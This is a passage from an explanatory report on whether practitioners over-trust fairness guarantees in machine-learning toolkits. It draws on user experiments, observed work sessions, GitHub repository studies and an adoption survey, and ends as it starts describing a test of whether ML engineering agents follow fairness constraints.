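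The people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed it more often when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). They gave the model an average trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 from the people who saw the least.

The effect on judgements of fairness was less consistent. On a seven-point scale, the group given the least information rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 on average, while the other groups each averaged 4.8. The groups didn't differ reliably when asked about gender bias, bias in general, or ethics. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or gender. Nobody in any group worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

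Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found what at first seems to be the opposite. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. In the experiments, 818 non-experts saw charts explaining how models decided on loans, then answered questions such as which way a decision would go and which factor had mattered most.

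The two results are compatible because the studies added different kinds of information. Correll and colleagues added details that had no bearing on fairness, and trust went up. Kaufman and colleagues made it clearer which factors drove the decision, and trust in biased models went down, as it should have.

Kaufman and colleagues also changed the model and the chart separately. Making the model less biased raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart, so that people perceived less bias in an equally biased model, raised trust by 0.19. A designer could therefore get almost half the gain in trust without making the model fairer.

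The wording of a verdict may also matter. Kaufman summarises an earlier project, *My Model Is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), which tested more than 1,500 people and found that telling them outright that a model was biased had a bigger effect than showing them its biased record. A favourable verdict such as "passed" might likewise influence people more than the numbers behind it, but this is a guess, because the summary describes only verdicts of bias.

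### Would practitioners over-trust a guarantee?

Unlike the irrelevant charts, a certificate from a guaranteeing component is evidence about fairness, because the model has passed a safety test, so a practitioner who sees one should become more confident. In the earlier example of 1,000 banks, where half of the candidate models were fair and 80% of the fair ones passed, a pass should raise a practitioner's confidence that a model is fair from 50% to at least 94%. The more worrying kind of over-trust would be to become just as confident that the model meets requirements nobody tested.

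The bar exam model shows how large that mistake could be. If Black men make up 6% of the male candidates, the model passes 94% of men and 100% of women, a gap of only 6 percentage points. A practitioner who limits the gap between men and women to 0.15, with δ = 0.05 and 2,000 people of each sex in the safety data, would get an upper bound of about 0.126. The model would satisfy the constraint, and the guarantee would be sound. Yet if half of the Black candidates are men, the model passes 50% of Black candidates and 100% of everyone else. A constraint on race would easily have caught this disparity.

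Practitioners are better placed to notice a problem than the people in Correll and colleagues' experiment, because they can look at the data, run other tests and read the constraint, which they may have written themselves. Retrograde's users were practitioners, and they became more sceptical when they had more information. But Retrograde drew their attention to problems, and a practitioner whose code returns `True` for `passed_safety` has no such prompt to keep looking.

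Expertise doesn't reliably prevent misreading either. Li and Toxtli-Hernández cite Kaur and colleagues (2020) as finding that even data scientists struggle to correctly interpret interpretability tools, which are meant to explain why a model makes its predictions. According to Kaufman and colleagues, other research has found that practitioners can over-trust visualisations from such tools and mistakenly dismiss suspicious results. Harrison and colleagues mention studies where fairness toolkits encouraged a "checkbox culture", in which data scientists didn't look for the reasons behind a disparity.

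These findings come from people more like the developers and data scientists who would use these components, but they still concern explanations and toolkits without guarantees. Explanations are often hard to read, whereas the output of a safety test is very easy to read but hard to interpret. That could make over-trust worse, because nothing about the output looks confusing. However, components with guarantees sometimes return no model. A practitioner who has just seen "No Solution Found" four times knows that a model can fail the test, which may help them interpret a pass correctly. They might also be so relieved by a pass on the fifth try that they stop asking questions.

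The experiments are enough evidence to treat over-trust in guarantees as a serious risk, but they don't show how common it would be. The increase of 13 percentage points in agreement was among lay people looking at charts, so it doesn't estimate how data scientists would behave with the Seldonian Toolkit. The experiments also don't show how much guarantees would help. Fairkit-learn and Retrograde seem to have helped people build fairer models, but by showing them information, whereas a component that guarantees fairness takes over part of the decision.

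### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful experiment would ask practising data scientists to build a loan model for a fictional bank and then recommend whether to use it. The applicants would be artificial, as in Harrison and colleagues' study, so that the researchers would know every model's true gaps. Each participant would use one of three tools at random:

- Fairlearn on its own.
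- Fairlearn with a ready-made check that reports the gap on held-out records, with a margin of error.
- The Seldonian Toolkit.

The experiment includes the middle option because the benchmark tests left it out. If people using that option did as well as people using the toolkit, practitioners would need only the final check and could keep the training methods they already know.

Every participant would receive the same written brief, in which the bank says that it must not disadvantage applicants of any race or sex, and gives numerical limits. They would also receive a constraint supposedly written by a colleague. For half the participants, this constraint would match the brief, and for the other half it would be wrong because it compares only men with women. The researchers would design the data so that an accurate model could meet the wrong constraint while refusing most Black men, much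 like the bar exam model. Anyone who compared the constraint with the brief, or checked approvals by race, could discover the mistake.

Including the wrong constraint is the most important part of the design because it would show whether a pass discourages practitioners from checking what they have been testing. With the right constraint, a guaranteeing component should do well almost by definition, and the experiment would mostly repeat the benchmarks with human participants. Kaufman has started work on a related question, how well people cope with incorrect plain-language descriptions of formal requirements for code, but that work concerns ordinary software rather than fairness.

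The first batch of data should be too small for most fair models to pass. Participants could request more records, but only after a delay that reduces their working time. The researchers would then see what people do after "No Solution Found". They should also log every use of the safety data.

The main outcome would be the share of participants who recommend a model that violates the bank's brief. On its own, that measure would favour a tool that never returns anything, so the researchers should also count how many participants recommend a model that is both fair and accurate enough to use. Time spent is worth recording too. The researchers could measure over-trust directly by asking participants how likely the model is to meet the limit for sex and, separately, the limit for race. Participants who had tested only the limit for sex should be much less sure about the limit for race.

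Such an experiment would need more participants than the existing experiments had. If 40% of one group and 20% of another recommend an unfair model, the experiment needs about 82 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 17 per group, as in the Retrograde experiment, the chance is about one in four. Three tools and two constraints make six groups, or 492 people. At $80 each, paying them would cost about $39,000.

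Finding 492 participants would be harder than paying them. Harrison and colleagues screened 4,771 people on one recruitment site to get 42 who finished the task. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 56,000 people. Recruiting through employers might be more realistic. Researchers could also halve the number of participants by giving each person two projects, one with the right constraint and one with the wrong one, but anyone who catches the mistake in the first project will probably be on guard in the second.

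A smaller version is feasible. LASER, the University of Massachusetts laboratory that Brun co-directs, has run a controlled study in which 40 developers used automatically suggested fixes for software bugs. A study of that size could compare two tools under the wrong constraint, but it would detect only a very large difference.

The results might well point in both directions. Here is an invented example of the share of participants who recommend an unfair model:

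| | Right constraint | Wrong constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 20% | 40% |
| Seldonian Toolkit | 5% | 60% |

In this case the toolkit prevents many unfair models when the constraint is right, but its users are less likely to notice when the constraint is wrong. Which tool is better then depends on how often constraints are wrong. If that share is q, the toolkit leads to fewer unfair models as long as

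0.05(1 − q) + 0.60q < 0.20(1 − q) + 0.40q,

which holds when q is below about 43%. A bank with careful reviewers should then choose the toolkit, while a bank whose engineers copy constraints from a tutorial might be better off with Fairlearn. The experiment can't supply q itself, because the researchers decide how many participants get the wrong constraint. Estimating it would require looking at the constraints that practitioners write at work.

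## Observed work sessions: what practitioners do with a fairness toolkit

Researchers do not seem to have published observations of practitioners writing fairness constraints for a component that guarantees fairness. In the three closest studies, researchers gave practitioners a task to work through with a fairness toolkit and asked for their views. Those toolkits measured or mitigated unfairness but did not guarantee fairness, so every judgement below about what a guarantee would change is inferred from how the Seldonian Toolkit works.

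### Three sets of sessions

In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. The survey and interview answers showed that the toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, but that their design and their presentation of fairness results needed substantial improvement. Richardson and colleagues turned the feedback into a rubric for judging toolkits. A strong influence isn't necessarily good, because people who rely on badly presented results may make worse decisions than they would have without them.

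The study probably grew out of work at Spotify. Richardson's CV lists a 2020 internship there that included a user study of how usable and insightful fairness tools were at work, and both internship mentors co-authored the paper. Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* describes a similar experience. Its researchers and product teams tested which toolkits could work with the company's recommendation systems, and found that the toolkits needed continued effort to be effective in practice.

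Deng and colleagues (2022) asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while using two toolkits for the first time, and ran an online survey to see how widely the findings applied. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, summarise this and similar interview studies. The toolkits helped practitioners develop fairer models and learn about fairness. But practitioners struggled to use the toolkits and to make them work with other software, and they often redefined their task inappropriately to fit the tool. Deng's participants also recognised the limits of their knowledge and wanted help from experts in the field where the model would be used.

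Balayn and colleagues ran sessions with 30 practitioners in 2022. Ten had no practical experience with fairness methods, 11 knew Fairlearn, and nine knew AI Fairness 360. Everyone started with the same task. A hospital wanted to lower its costs and improve its services, and asked whether machine learning could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Participants received a dataset in an online notebook, where they could run code, and talked through what they would do. When someone described a step the researchers had anticipated, the researchers supplied the code.

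The ten newcomers then had a tutorial that explained fairness definitions and mitigation methods and demonstrated one of the two toolkits on credit data. Their second task was for an insurer that wanted to optimise its prices by predicting who would use a lot of medical services. The researchers had planted problems in both datasets. In the hospital data, for example, a patient's region was a close stand-in for race.

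Participants could describe a step without carrying it out, so the results partly reflect what people say they would do. They were also unpaid volunteers, sought partly through the toolkits' own chat channels, so they were probably more interested in fairness than most practitioners. *A Framework for Fairness* (Richardson and Gilbert, 2021) found that practitioners make little use of such tools. The sessions therefore show what happens once someone has opened a toolkit, which many practitioners never do.

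### Before and after the tutorial

In the hospital task, the newcomers didn't think about fairness on their own. In the insurance task, after the tutorial, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, compared fairness metrics with each other and with accuracy, and considered ways to reduce the gaps. Their reasoning was sometimes superficial. One participant said that seeing the toolkit work made them realise "it's not only about the dataset, but there's bias everywhere." Another could imagine running a quick check and finding something they hadn't thought of.

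Not all of the credit belongs to the toolkit. The tutorial taught the idea of fairness as well as the software, and no group learned the idea without the software. The interviews also had an effect. When asked whether the toolkit had changed their view of harm, one newcomer gave more credit to the discussion as a whole and said they wouldn't have considered some of the issues without the interviewer's questions. The researchers limited this effect by waiting until after the second task to ask newcomers about harms they had overlooked.

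Practitioners who already knew a toolkit mainly used it to work faster and to discuss fairness with colleagues.

Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits widened or narrowed the range of harms that people considered. Possible harms in the tasks included the insurer charging sick people more, a wrong prediction affecting a patient's family, and the hospital data recording gender as one of two values. With 30 interviews and no numerical measure, they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

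A guarantee would probably not change this. The constraints in the Seldonian Toolkit's fairness examples limit differences in a model's outputs or errors, and none of them addresses whether an insurer should set prices this way.

### Box-ticking

Some participants computed every fairness metric the toolkits offered without considering what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once a few metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience of fairness and two of the 11 with the most. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large between the newcomers and the most experienced group would occur about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

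More than half of the practitioners with fairness experience were worried about this themselves. One said that many companies treat fairness as "just a small checkbox". Another warned that people can easily assume they have dealt with fairness once they have used a particular library or constraint. A third saw the opposite effect and thought the toolkits' biggest benefit was making practitioners realise how difficult fairness is.

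People who know the danger of trusting a toolkit too much can still do so. One participant told the interviewers that if a toolkit correctly implements the techniques, "I have faith in it." The supplement by Balayn and colleagues reports that the same person criticised the attitude "My metric is good, so my model is good". A practitioner's general views about fairness may therefore be a poor predictor of how carefully they will read a particular result.

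How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. The ten participants who had learned about it through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams all based their choices on the case at hand. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. One person whose course had used case studies spotted several harms, while four whose machine-learning ethics courses had introduced toolkits spotted none.

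These groups are tiny, and people who sought out ethics researchers were probably already more thoughtful about fairness. Experience with machine learning in general may also help. Three participants who were new to fairness but had long experience building models checked performance by subgroup without knowing the term "equalized odds". In the Retrograde experiment, nobody without early warnings did this. Participants also said their employers' incentives, such as whether they got time to investigate harms, affected what they did.

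A component that guarantees fairness could discourage box-ticking or encourage it. The practitioner has to write down a constraint and a limit, which requires a decision unless they copy the constraint from a tutorial. But the output `passed_safety = True` looks more like a ticked box than anything in Fairlearn does.

### Choosing a metric

Eleven of the 30 participants said they would compute all the available metrics. One said "there are a million different metrics" and would start with statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, then go down the list. Others first considered the consequences of a mistake. One pointed out that false negatives and false positives both do harm, so they would have to think about how much harm each does before choosing a metric. Another said they wouldn't know which metric suited the hospital, but expected a doctor would.

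An invented version of the hospital task shows why the choice matters. Suppose the hospital uses the model to decide which patients get a follow-up call. It has 100 patients from group A, of whom 30 will be readmitted unless they get a call, and 100 from group B, of whom 10 will. It can make 40 calls, exactly enough for everyone who needs one. Demographic parity would require 20 calls to each group. At least ten group A patients who needed a call would then not get one, while at least ten group B patients would get a call they didn't need.

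A guaranteeing component given that constraint would enforce it with high confidence. The practitioner could instead limit the difference in how often the model catches patients who need a call:

`abs((TPR | [A]) - (TPR | [B])) <= 0.05`

Even with a component that guarantees fairness, the practitioner still has to decide which of these constraints suits the hospital, because the toolkit can't determine that. A bad choice is also more serious than with a measuring component, because the constraint affects how the model is trained. Someone who looks at the wrong metric first in a measuring component can still notice the right one further down the list.

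Constraining every available metric doesn't solve the problem either, because it can require more data and some of the constraints might conflict. If a practitioner divides an overall failure probability of 0.05 evenly among five constraints, each gets 0.01. In the approval example, the constraint on approval rates would then need 1,199 people per group in the safety data instead of 877. A constraint on equal opportunity counts only people who would repay. If half of each group would repay, that constraint would need about 2,400 people per group for the same gap and limit.

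A practitioner who tried the listed constraints one by one would therefore often get "No Solution Found". That might prompt them to choose more carefully, or to keep whichever constraint happened to pass. The graphical builder, which lets a doctor or another expert write the constraint, would help more if the expert took part.

### Preparing the data

Balayn and colleagues planted problems that arise before anyone computes a score. In the insurance data, 21% of the records lacked a patient's weight, and most of those patients were women. Some participants, including experienced ones, relied on rules of thumb such as "deleting incomplete records always improves a model." Suppose a dataset has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and all 2,100 incomplete records belong to women. Deleting those records leaves 2,900 women. The safety test then covers only women whose weight was recorded, and they may differ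 from the rest.

Duplicate records threaten a guarantee more directly. The insurance data contained 20% duplicates, while the safety test assumes that records are independent. In the approval example, a model with an observed gap of 0.05 passed with 1,000 records per group, because the upper bound was 0.144 against a limit of 0.15. If 200 of the records in each group were copies, each group would contain only 800 people. Removing the copies would raise the bound to 0.155, even if the observed gap stayed the same, and the model would fail.

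Duplicate records can also put the same patient in both the candidate data and the safety data, so the test partly reuses records the model has already seen. The same errors would distort the scores from a component that only measures fairness, but those scores come with no guarantee about new data. For a practitioner who cleans data by rule of thumb, a guarantee is therefore worse in one respect, because it makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

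### Interpreting a score

A score alone doesn't show how much of a gap is due to chance. The hospital data was 74% white and 20% African American, with the rest split among four other categories. Suppose there are 10,000 records, the four small categories have about 150 people each, and 60% of every group goes into the safety data, which leaves about 90 people per small category. With δ = 0.05, as in the approval example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.156 for one such group's rate. A strict safety test with a limit of 0.15 would therefore reject the model even if the observed gap were zero.

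This is one place where a guarantee would help. A newcomer reading a list of scores can easily mistake a small gap among 90 people for good evidence of fairness, whereas a safety test automatically accounts for group size. However, a measuring component that reports margins of error could provide much of the same benefit.

Users could still misunderstand a fairness score if a component guaranteed it. One experienced participant expected people to misuse metrics such as the statistical parity difference because many don't know the definitions. Some newcomers misunderstood even the word "bias" as purely a statistical skew, and one gave the example of noise from a particular blood pressure monitor. Someone who thinks of bias that way could believe that passing a fairness constraint reflects the quality of the measurements.

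When interviewers asked about the limitations of fairness metrics and mitigation methods, many participants couldn't think of any conceptual ones. Only 20% of participants mentioned distribution shift, which can invalidate a Seldonian guarantee. If that share is typical, most users of a guaranteeing component wouldn't think to ask whether next year's patients will resemble last year's. Seeing a model pass the component's fairness test could make them even less likely to ask, given what the over-trust experiments found about reassuring information.

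### Fitting the tool to the task

Participants' complaints about the toolkits were often mundane. One objected to the "ridiculous data structure" that AI Fairness 360 required. Another found Fairlearn natural to use with scikit-learn but much harder with the software their field uses for very large datasets. A third avoided putting a toolkit into a live product because the toolkit relied on outdated versions of other libraries. Some participants chose Fairlearn because they thought it was more compatible, while others chose AI Fairness 360 for the same reason.

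Some difficulties came from the fairness methods themselves. One participant wanted to treat weight as a protected attribute but wasn't sure any fairness metric could handle a continuous quantity. Another, who worked in finance, had to combine and modify several methods, and said none could make loan decisions fair to individuals rather than groups. Balayn and colleagues found that missing functions were seldom a major obstacle, because people switched to other methods or designed their own. The researchers suspected that beginners would instead settle for whatever the toolkit offered.

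A component that guarantees fairness would probably make most of this worse. A component that only measures fairness needs just a model's predictions, so it works with nearly any model, but the Seldonian Toolkit controls training and doesn't support random forests. Its last listed releases date from 2024, so the participant who avoided outdated libraries might well reject it. But practitioners can write their own constraints and add their own statistics, so the toolkit is more flexible than a fixed set of metrics.

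Practitioners' habit of redefining a task to suit the tool is a bigger worry, because "No Solution Found" gives them a new reason to do it. A practitioner with too few people in each racial group could merge the groups, as had already happened in the insurance data, which recorded race only as white or non-white.

Suppose the safety data for a loan model contains 1,000 white applicants, 800 applicants from one minority, and 200 from another. The model approves 50% of each of the first two groups but only 25% of the third. Merging the two minorities gives a non-white group with an approval rate of 45%. The observed gap is then 5 points with 1,000 people on each side, the same case that passed in the approval example, so the model would get its guarantee despite a 25-point gap for the smaller minority. Merging groups this way can seem sensible when data is scarce, and the output would not reveal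 the problem.

### Explaining results to colleagues

Toolkits can help practitioners talk to people who don't write code. One participant said that fairness toolkits gave business colleagues a technical way into the topic. A component that guarantees fairness might help more, since a manager can discuss a limit of 15 percentage points more easily than a page of scores. A colleague can also object that the limit is too loose or that the constraint compares the wrong groups.

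The confidence level is harder to explain. It means that if we repeated the whole procedure with new data, at most one run in 20 would give us a model whose approval rates for men and women differ by more than 15 points. In a meeting, someone could easily shorten this to "the model is 95% fair" or "the model is certified fair". Either phrase would mislead a colleague more than an unexplained score, because it sounds like a conclusion.

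"No Solution Found" may be the hardest result to explain. The practitioner has to tell a manager that there is no model, that this doesn't mean the model was unfair, and that more data might or might not help. Practitioners don't have to explain this when they use a toolkit that always returns a model.

Some mitigation methods are awkward to explain for other reasons. One participant thought it would be a problem for a company to say publicly that it had altered some of a model's outputs for fairness, because people might see this as adding bias. Another said that using a different cut-off score for each group means holding people to different standards, which may or may not be justifiable. The Seldonian Toolkit builds the fairness constraint into training instead of altering finished decisions, which may be easier to defend. But a constrained model can still refuse someone an unconstrained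 model would have approved, and that person may not care when the change was made.

### Knowing when to stop

Participants had no agreed way to decide when a model was fair enough. Some stopped when a few metrics looked acceptable, or balanced fairness against accuracy without a clear basis. Others said that someone else should judge. One named the communities affected by the model, another named whoever had commissioned it, and a third wanted to ask all the stakeholders. Another participant pointed out that improving one metric, even by a lot, can make others worse, so a practitioner who keeps adjusting a model may never find a natural place to stop.

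Guarantees should help most here, because the practitioner sets the limit in advance. If the model passes, nobody has to decide afterwards whether a gap of 0.12 is small enough, or whether another two points of accuracy would justify a larger gap. It is also harder to change the limit to suit a model someone already wants to use.

Someone still has to set the limit, so the participants' disagreement about who should judge would move to an earlier stage. After "No Solution Found", the practitioner also has to decide when to stop retrying, and each retry is another chance for an unfair model to pass. One participant remarked that everybody has deadlines and that fairness adds to the work. A practitioner under that pressure would do well to agree before the first run how many attempts to make and what the bank or hospital will do if they all fail.

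A pass can also make people stop checking too early. Balayn and colleagues recommend that toolkits use pop-up warnings and attention checks, but add that practitioners don't always heed Fairlearn's existing warnings. A component that guarantees fairness could make the warning part of its result by returning, along with `True`, the groups compared, the number of people in each, the limit, the upper bound, and any protected attributes in the data that no constraint covered. In the loan example with merged groups, race wouldn't be listed as untested, but a breakdown of the 1,000 non-white applicants would give the practitioner a reason to check the smaller minority before releasing the model.

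## Code repositories and surveys: who uses fairness toolkits and for what

Most public projects that use fairness toolkits are tutorials, coursework or research. Public code shows what people choose to use on their own, whereas in observed sessions researchers give practitioners a toolkit. The studies of this code looked only for libraries that measure or mitigate unfairness, so they could not have found anyone using a component that guarantees fairness.

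### What 204 repositories used the libraries for

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub for 13 fairness libraries. They started with 23 from research articles and two online lists, and kept those that were open-source, worked in Python, and measured or mitigated bias. They also dropped two because their names were too common; a search for "parity", for example, also turned up blockchain software.

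Six of the 13 toolkits only measure bias, and seven, including AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, can also mitigate it. None guarantees fairness. The closest in name is Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, a method in the EthicML library, but it certifies that a list of rules is the best one for the training data, not that the rules will be fair to new people. None of the real-world projects in the study used this method.

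On 20 March 2025, the search found 1,885 repositories. Das and colleagues used a program to discard those that mentioned a library only in a comment or imported it without using it, then removed other false matches by hand. They also excluded projects that addressed a real-world problem but had only one contributor, because they considered these private. Of the remaining 204 repositories, 144 (71%) used the libraries for learning or exploration and 60 (29%) applied them to real-world problems.

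The study excluded one-person projects only if they addressed real problems, which raised the share of learning projects. But it searched ordinary Python files and skipped notebooks, where people write most tutorials, and this probably lowered the share.

Das and colleagues sorted the repositories into 17 use cases. Five involved learning and 14 involved real problems; two, monitoring and bias detection, were in both groups. Tutorials on mitigating bias made up 45% of all repositories. Of the 60 real-world projects, 32 made predictions, 20 analysed data or models, and eight helped people build or run machine-learning systems. Monitoring services and credit approval were the most common real-world uses. Other projects predicted which HIV patients would stay in care, how long patients would be in hospital, and which public contracts were at risk of corruption.

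The label "real-world" describes a project's topic better than its use. One project, about the use of force by London's police, may have been coursework, since its name includes what looks like a university module code. The source code doesn't show whether a police force, hospital or bank ever used any of these models.

Fifty of the 60 projects relied on general-purpose counts, such as the number of false positives, which practitioners can use to build a fairness measure. Only ten directly used a metric that compares groups, such as demographic parity. None used the libraries' metrics for subgroups defined by a combination of attributes, so a model that treated Black women badly could have gone unnoticed if its averages for women and for Black people looked acceptable.

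At least 11 of the 60 projects used a mitigation method. Training under a fairness constraint accounted for 21% of all uses of mitigation, the same share as resampling the data. The constraint methods are the most similar to Seldonian algorithms of any in the study, and their use shows that some practitioners accept a library that takes over part of the training.

### What people raise with the libraries' developers

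Das and colleagues also collected 989 issues and 3,223 comments from 11 of the libraries. An issue is a public post that reports a problem, asks a question or suggests a change. A program grouped the 4,212 posts by the words they had in common, and the researchers merged and named the groups, ending up with ten topics. These are some of them, with approximate counts calculated from the percentages:

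| Topic | Share of posts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Using datasets | 33% | 1,390 |
| Asking for opinions | 20% | 830 |
| Choosing and preparing the model's inputs | 12% | 505 |
| Understanding definitions of fairness | 2% | 90 |
| Measuring performance | 1% | 40 |
| Troubleshooting | 1% | 40 |

According to the paper's abstract, developers "face lots of troubleshooting issues", which is hard to reconcile with the 1% in the last row. The labels may partly explain this, because installation problems have their own topic and errors caused by a dataset count under datasets.

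The 20% of posts classed as opinions is also a poor measure of how confused practitioners are. In some of these posts people ask which fairness metric to use, but in others a library's own developers debate matters such as whether to rely on an outside package. More than half of all the posts came from Fairlearn, so they reflect that project's habits more than the field's.

Few people asked what fairness means, although practitioners in the observed sessions often struggled to choose a metric. People who compute every metric in the list, or who misunderstand one without realising it, have no reason to post a question. The number of posts is therefore a better measure of problems that stop the code from running than of mistakes that go unnoticed.

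A component that guarantees fairness would do little to help with the most common topic. The Seldonian Toolkit's loan tutorial starts with a good deal of data preparation, and a practitioner whose dataset won't load can't run the safety test.

### Mostly measuring

A stricter search found even fewer applied projects. In March 2025, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub for repositories using any of seven toolkits for measuring and mitigating unfairness, this time including notebooks (*Fairness Set and Forgotten*). Of the 1,096 repositories they found, 275 reproduced experiments from research papers and 258 were academic or educational. Only 31 seemed to develop or apply a particular model in practice, and 20 remained after the researchers removed copies and projects that didn't actually use the toolkits.

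The latest versions of these 20 projects used the toolkits' functions in 106 places. Ninety-nine of these uses measured or displayed unfairness, and seven tried to reduce it. Only four projects had ever used a mitigation method. Two sets of metrics, one from Fairlearn and one from AI Fairness 360, accounted for 77 of the 106 uses.

The 93% may include problems that practitioners addressed without calling a mitigation function. Someone who finds a large gap can collect more data, remove a column or abandon the model. The search also missed functions that a programmer had renamed when importing them.

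Developers in these projects typically added code for measuring fairness early and kept it for a median of about 620 days, while they added mitigation code later and kept it for a median of 140. Cannavale and colleagues conclude from this pattern, which gave the paper its title, that developers "set and forget" their fairness checks.

The listed project dates make this hard to accept. KServe, a platform for running models, is the only one of the 20 with a history longer than 620 days, so the median can't describe a typical project. Seventeen lasted less than six months from first to last recorded change. Eight of those began between September and November 2024 and stopped between 9 and 17 December, and two of the eight appear to have the same course code in their names. Many were probably student projects that ended with the term. If so, their developers didn't change the fairness checks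 because they had stopped working on the projects altogether.

The more reliable findings are that public, applied projects rarely use fairness toolkits and that those that do mostly use them to measure bias. A shortage of mitigation software probably doesn't explain this, since 32 of the 62 tools in the survey by Mim and colleagues can mitigate bias. Most of the tools also cover common tasks. Fifty-two work with models that sort cases into categories, 34 with models that predict a number, and ten with language models.

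Practitioners may prefer software that doesn't change their model. They can compute a metric with a line or two of code after training, whereas the Seldonian Toolkit handles the training itself. Running only the toolkit's safety test on a finished model could suit them better because they wouldn't have to change how they train.

### Signs of use for the Seldonian Toolkit

Public records show about 18 months of active development on the toolkit, but little about who used it. piwheels lists 22 releases of the testing library, including one pre-release. Ten came out in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one on 14 January 2024, with nothing newer by December 2024.

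The Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog*, which has no dates, lists added support for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main libraries for neural networks, and a way to retrieve the upper bounds after a safety test. It also lists the addition of decision trees and random forests, so the lack of random forests mentioned earlier no longer applies.

Two of the bug fixes matter for the guarantee. One corrected the number of records used to calculate confidence intervals in some unusual cases. If that number is too high, the margin is too narrow and an unfair model can pass more often than δ allows. The other corrected how the toolkit split data into batches when a constraint applied to particular groups, as most fairness constraints do. The proof assumes correct code, and a library with few users has fewer people to notice bugs.

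Neither piwheels nor the changelog lists the toolkit's downloads or the projects that depend on it. A package with a similar name, *fair-seldonian*, has a public download count that could be mistaken for the toolkit's. In July 2026, its pepy.tech page showed 2,063 downloads, 744 of them in the previous 30 days. The page lists no author and no connection to the University of Massachusetts.

People probably didn't make most of the downloads either. The count includes automated traffic, and each of the package's four versions accounts for between 24% and 27% of the total. People usually install the newest version, so such an even split suggests automated systems that copy every version.

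There is therefore no good public evidence that practitioners without ties to the toolkit's developers use it at work, though some may. A researcher could get better evidence with little effort by searching GitHub for code that imports the toolkit, as Das and colleagues did for the other 13 libraries.

Researchers could use such a search to find errors as well as count users, because a Seldonian program has the constraint and δ written in its code. They could check how many programs compare the wrong groups, reverse an inequality, or set δ to 0.95 where the programmer meant 0.05. This would give a first estimate of how often practitioners write the wrong constraint, which the experiment proposed earlier could not provide.

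### What public code leaves out

The largest omission is company systems. A bank has little reason to publish its credit model, and Das and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for closed-source projects. A bank that expects questions from a regulator might check fairness far more often than a student does, or it might check less often to avoid creating a record of gaps it hasn't fixed.

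Companies may also measure fairness without a toolkit. Comparing approval rates for two groups takes a few lines of ordinary code, and Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't detect custom code like this. The search also covered only Python code on GitHub.

Even a complete copy of a company's code would omit most of the decisions behind it. The final version of a project rarely shows how many models failed a fairness check before one passed, or whether a manager loosened the limit between checks. To check the δ of a component that guarantees fairness, a reviewer would need a log of every safety test as well as the code.

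### Why practitioners say they adopt a toolkit

Surveys can reach people whose code is private. Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, asked 181 people in the software industry about fairness toolkits. They recruited respondents in August and September 2024 through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and favoured people who already knew about fairness tools. About 39% lived in the United States and 24% in the United Kingdom. A quarter were programmers, 15% were project managers, and 14% worked as data analysts, data engineers or data scientists. The survey asked about fairness toolkits in general, not specifically about those that guarantee fairness.

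The researchers used UTAUT2, a standard model of technology adoption, to estimate separately how strongly various beliefs predict people's intention to use a tool and their actual use of it. They left out the model's question about price because most fairness toolkits are free.

In the results below, a coefficient of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the predictor tend to score half a standard deviation higher on the outcome, with the other predictors held constant.

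| Predictor | Intention to use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the toolkit to improve one's work | 0.465 | – |
| Habit | 0.323 | 0.543 |
| Intention | – | 0.161 |
| Support and resources at work | 0.090 (not significant) | 0.091 (not significant) |
| Ease of use | 0.056 (not significant) | – |
| Other people's views | 0.011 (not significant) | – |
| Enjoyment | −0.067 (not significant) | – |

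The 0.543 may be a misprint for 0.453, since the statistics reported with it imply a value of about 0.45. Habit is the strongest predictor of use with either value.

Expectations and habits therefore matter at different stages. Expecting a toolkit to help makes people want to use it (coefficient 0.465), but intention is only weakly linked to use (0.161). The product of the two coefficients, about 0.07, is the indirect effect of expectations on use. A convincing proof of fairness might make a practitioner intend to try the Seldonian Toolkit but change little about their daily work.

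Voria and colleagues recommend building toolkits into daily work so that using them becomes a habit. The advice is sensible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People reported their own use on a single frequency scale, and describing a tool as a habit is almost the same as reporting frequent use. Because the survey took place only once, it also can't show whether habit leads to frequent use or the reverse.

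The survey found a weak association between workplace support and intention (a coefficient of 0.090). The data are compatible with coefficients from about −0.06 to 0.24, so the survey doesn't establish that employers' support is unimportant. Participants in the observed sessions said that this support affected what they did.

"Performance" is also ambiguous here. In the UTAUT2 model, it means doing one's job better, while Voria and colleagues take it to mean how well a toolkit measures or mitigates bias. A component that guarantees fairness could do well in the second sense and badly in the first. For example, a data scientist whose manager expects a model by Friday may feel that "No Solution Found" has made them worse at their job, even when rejecting the model was right.

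### When an AI agent writes the pipeline

Developers' habits matter less if software writes the code. Machine-learning engineering agents are AI systems that take raw data and a plain-language request, then write, run and revise a program that trains a model. The user might be a doctor who never reads the program.

*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested whether two machine learning engineering agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, would follow fairness instructions. The agents had to build models that detect skin cancer from photographs equally well on light and dark skin. They received more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone, and the researchers tested the resulting models on 656 images from a separate collection.

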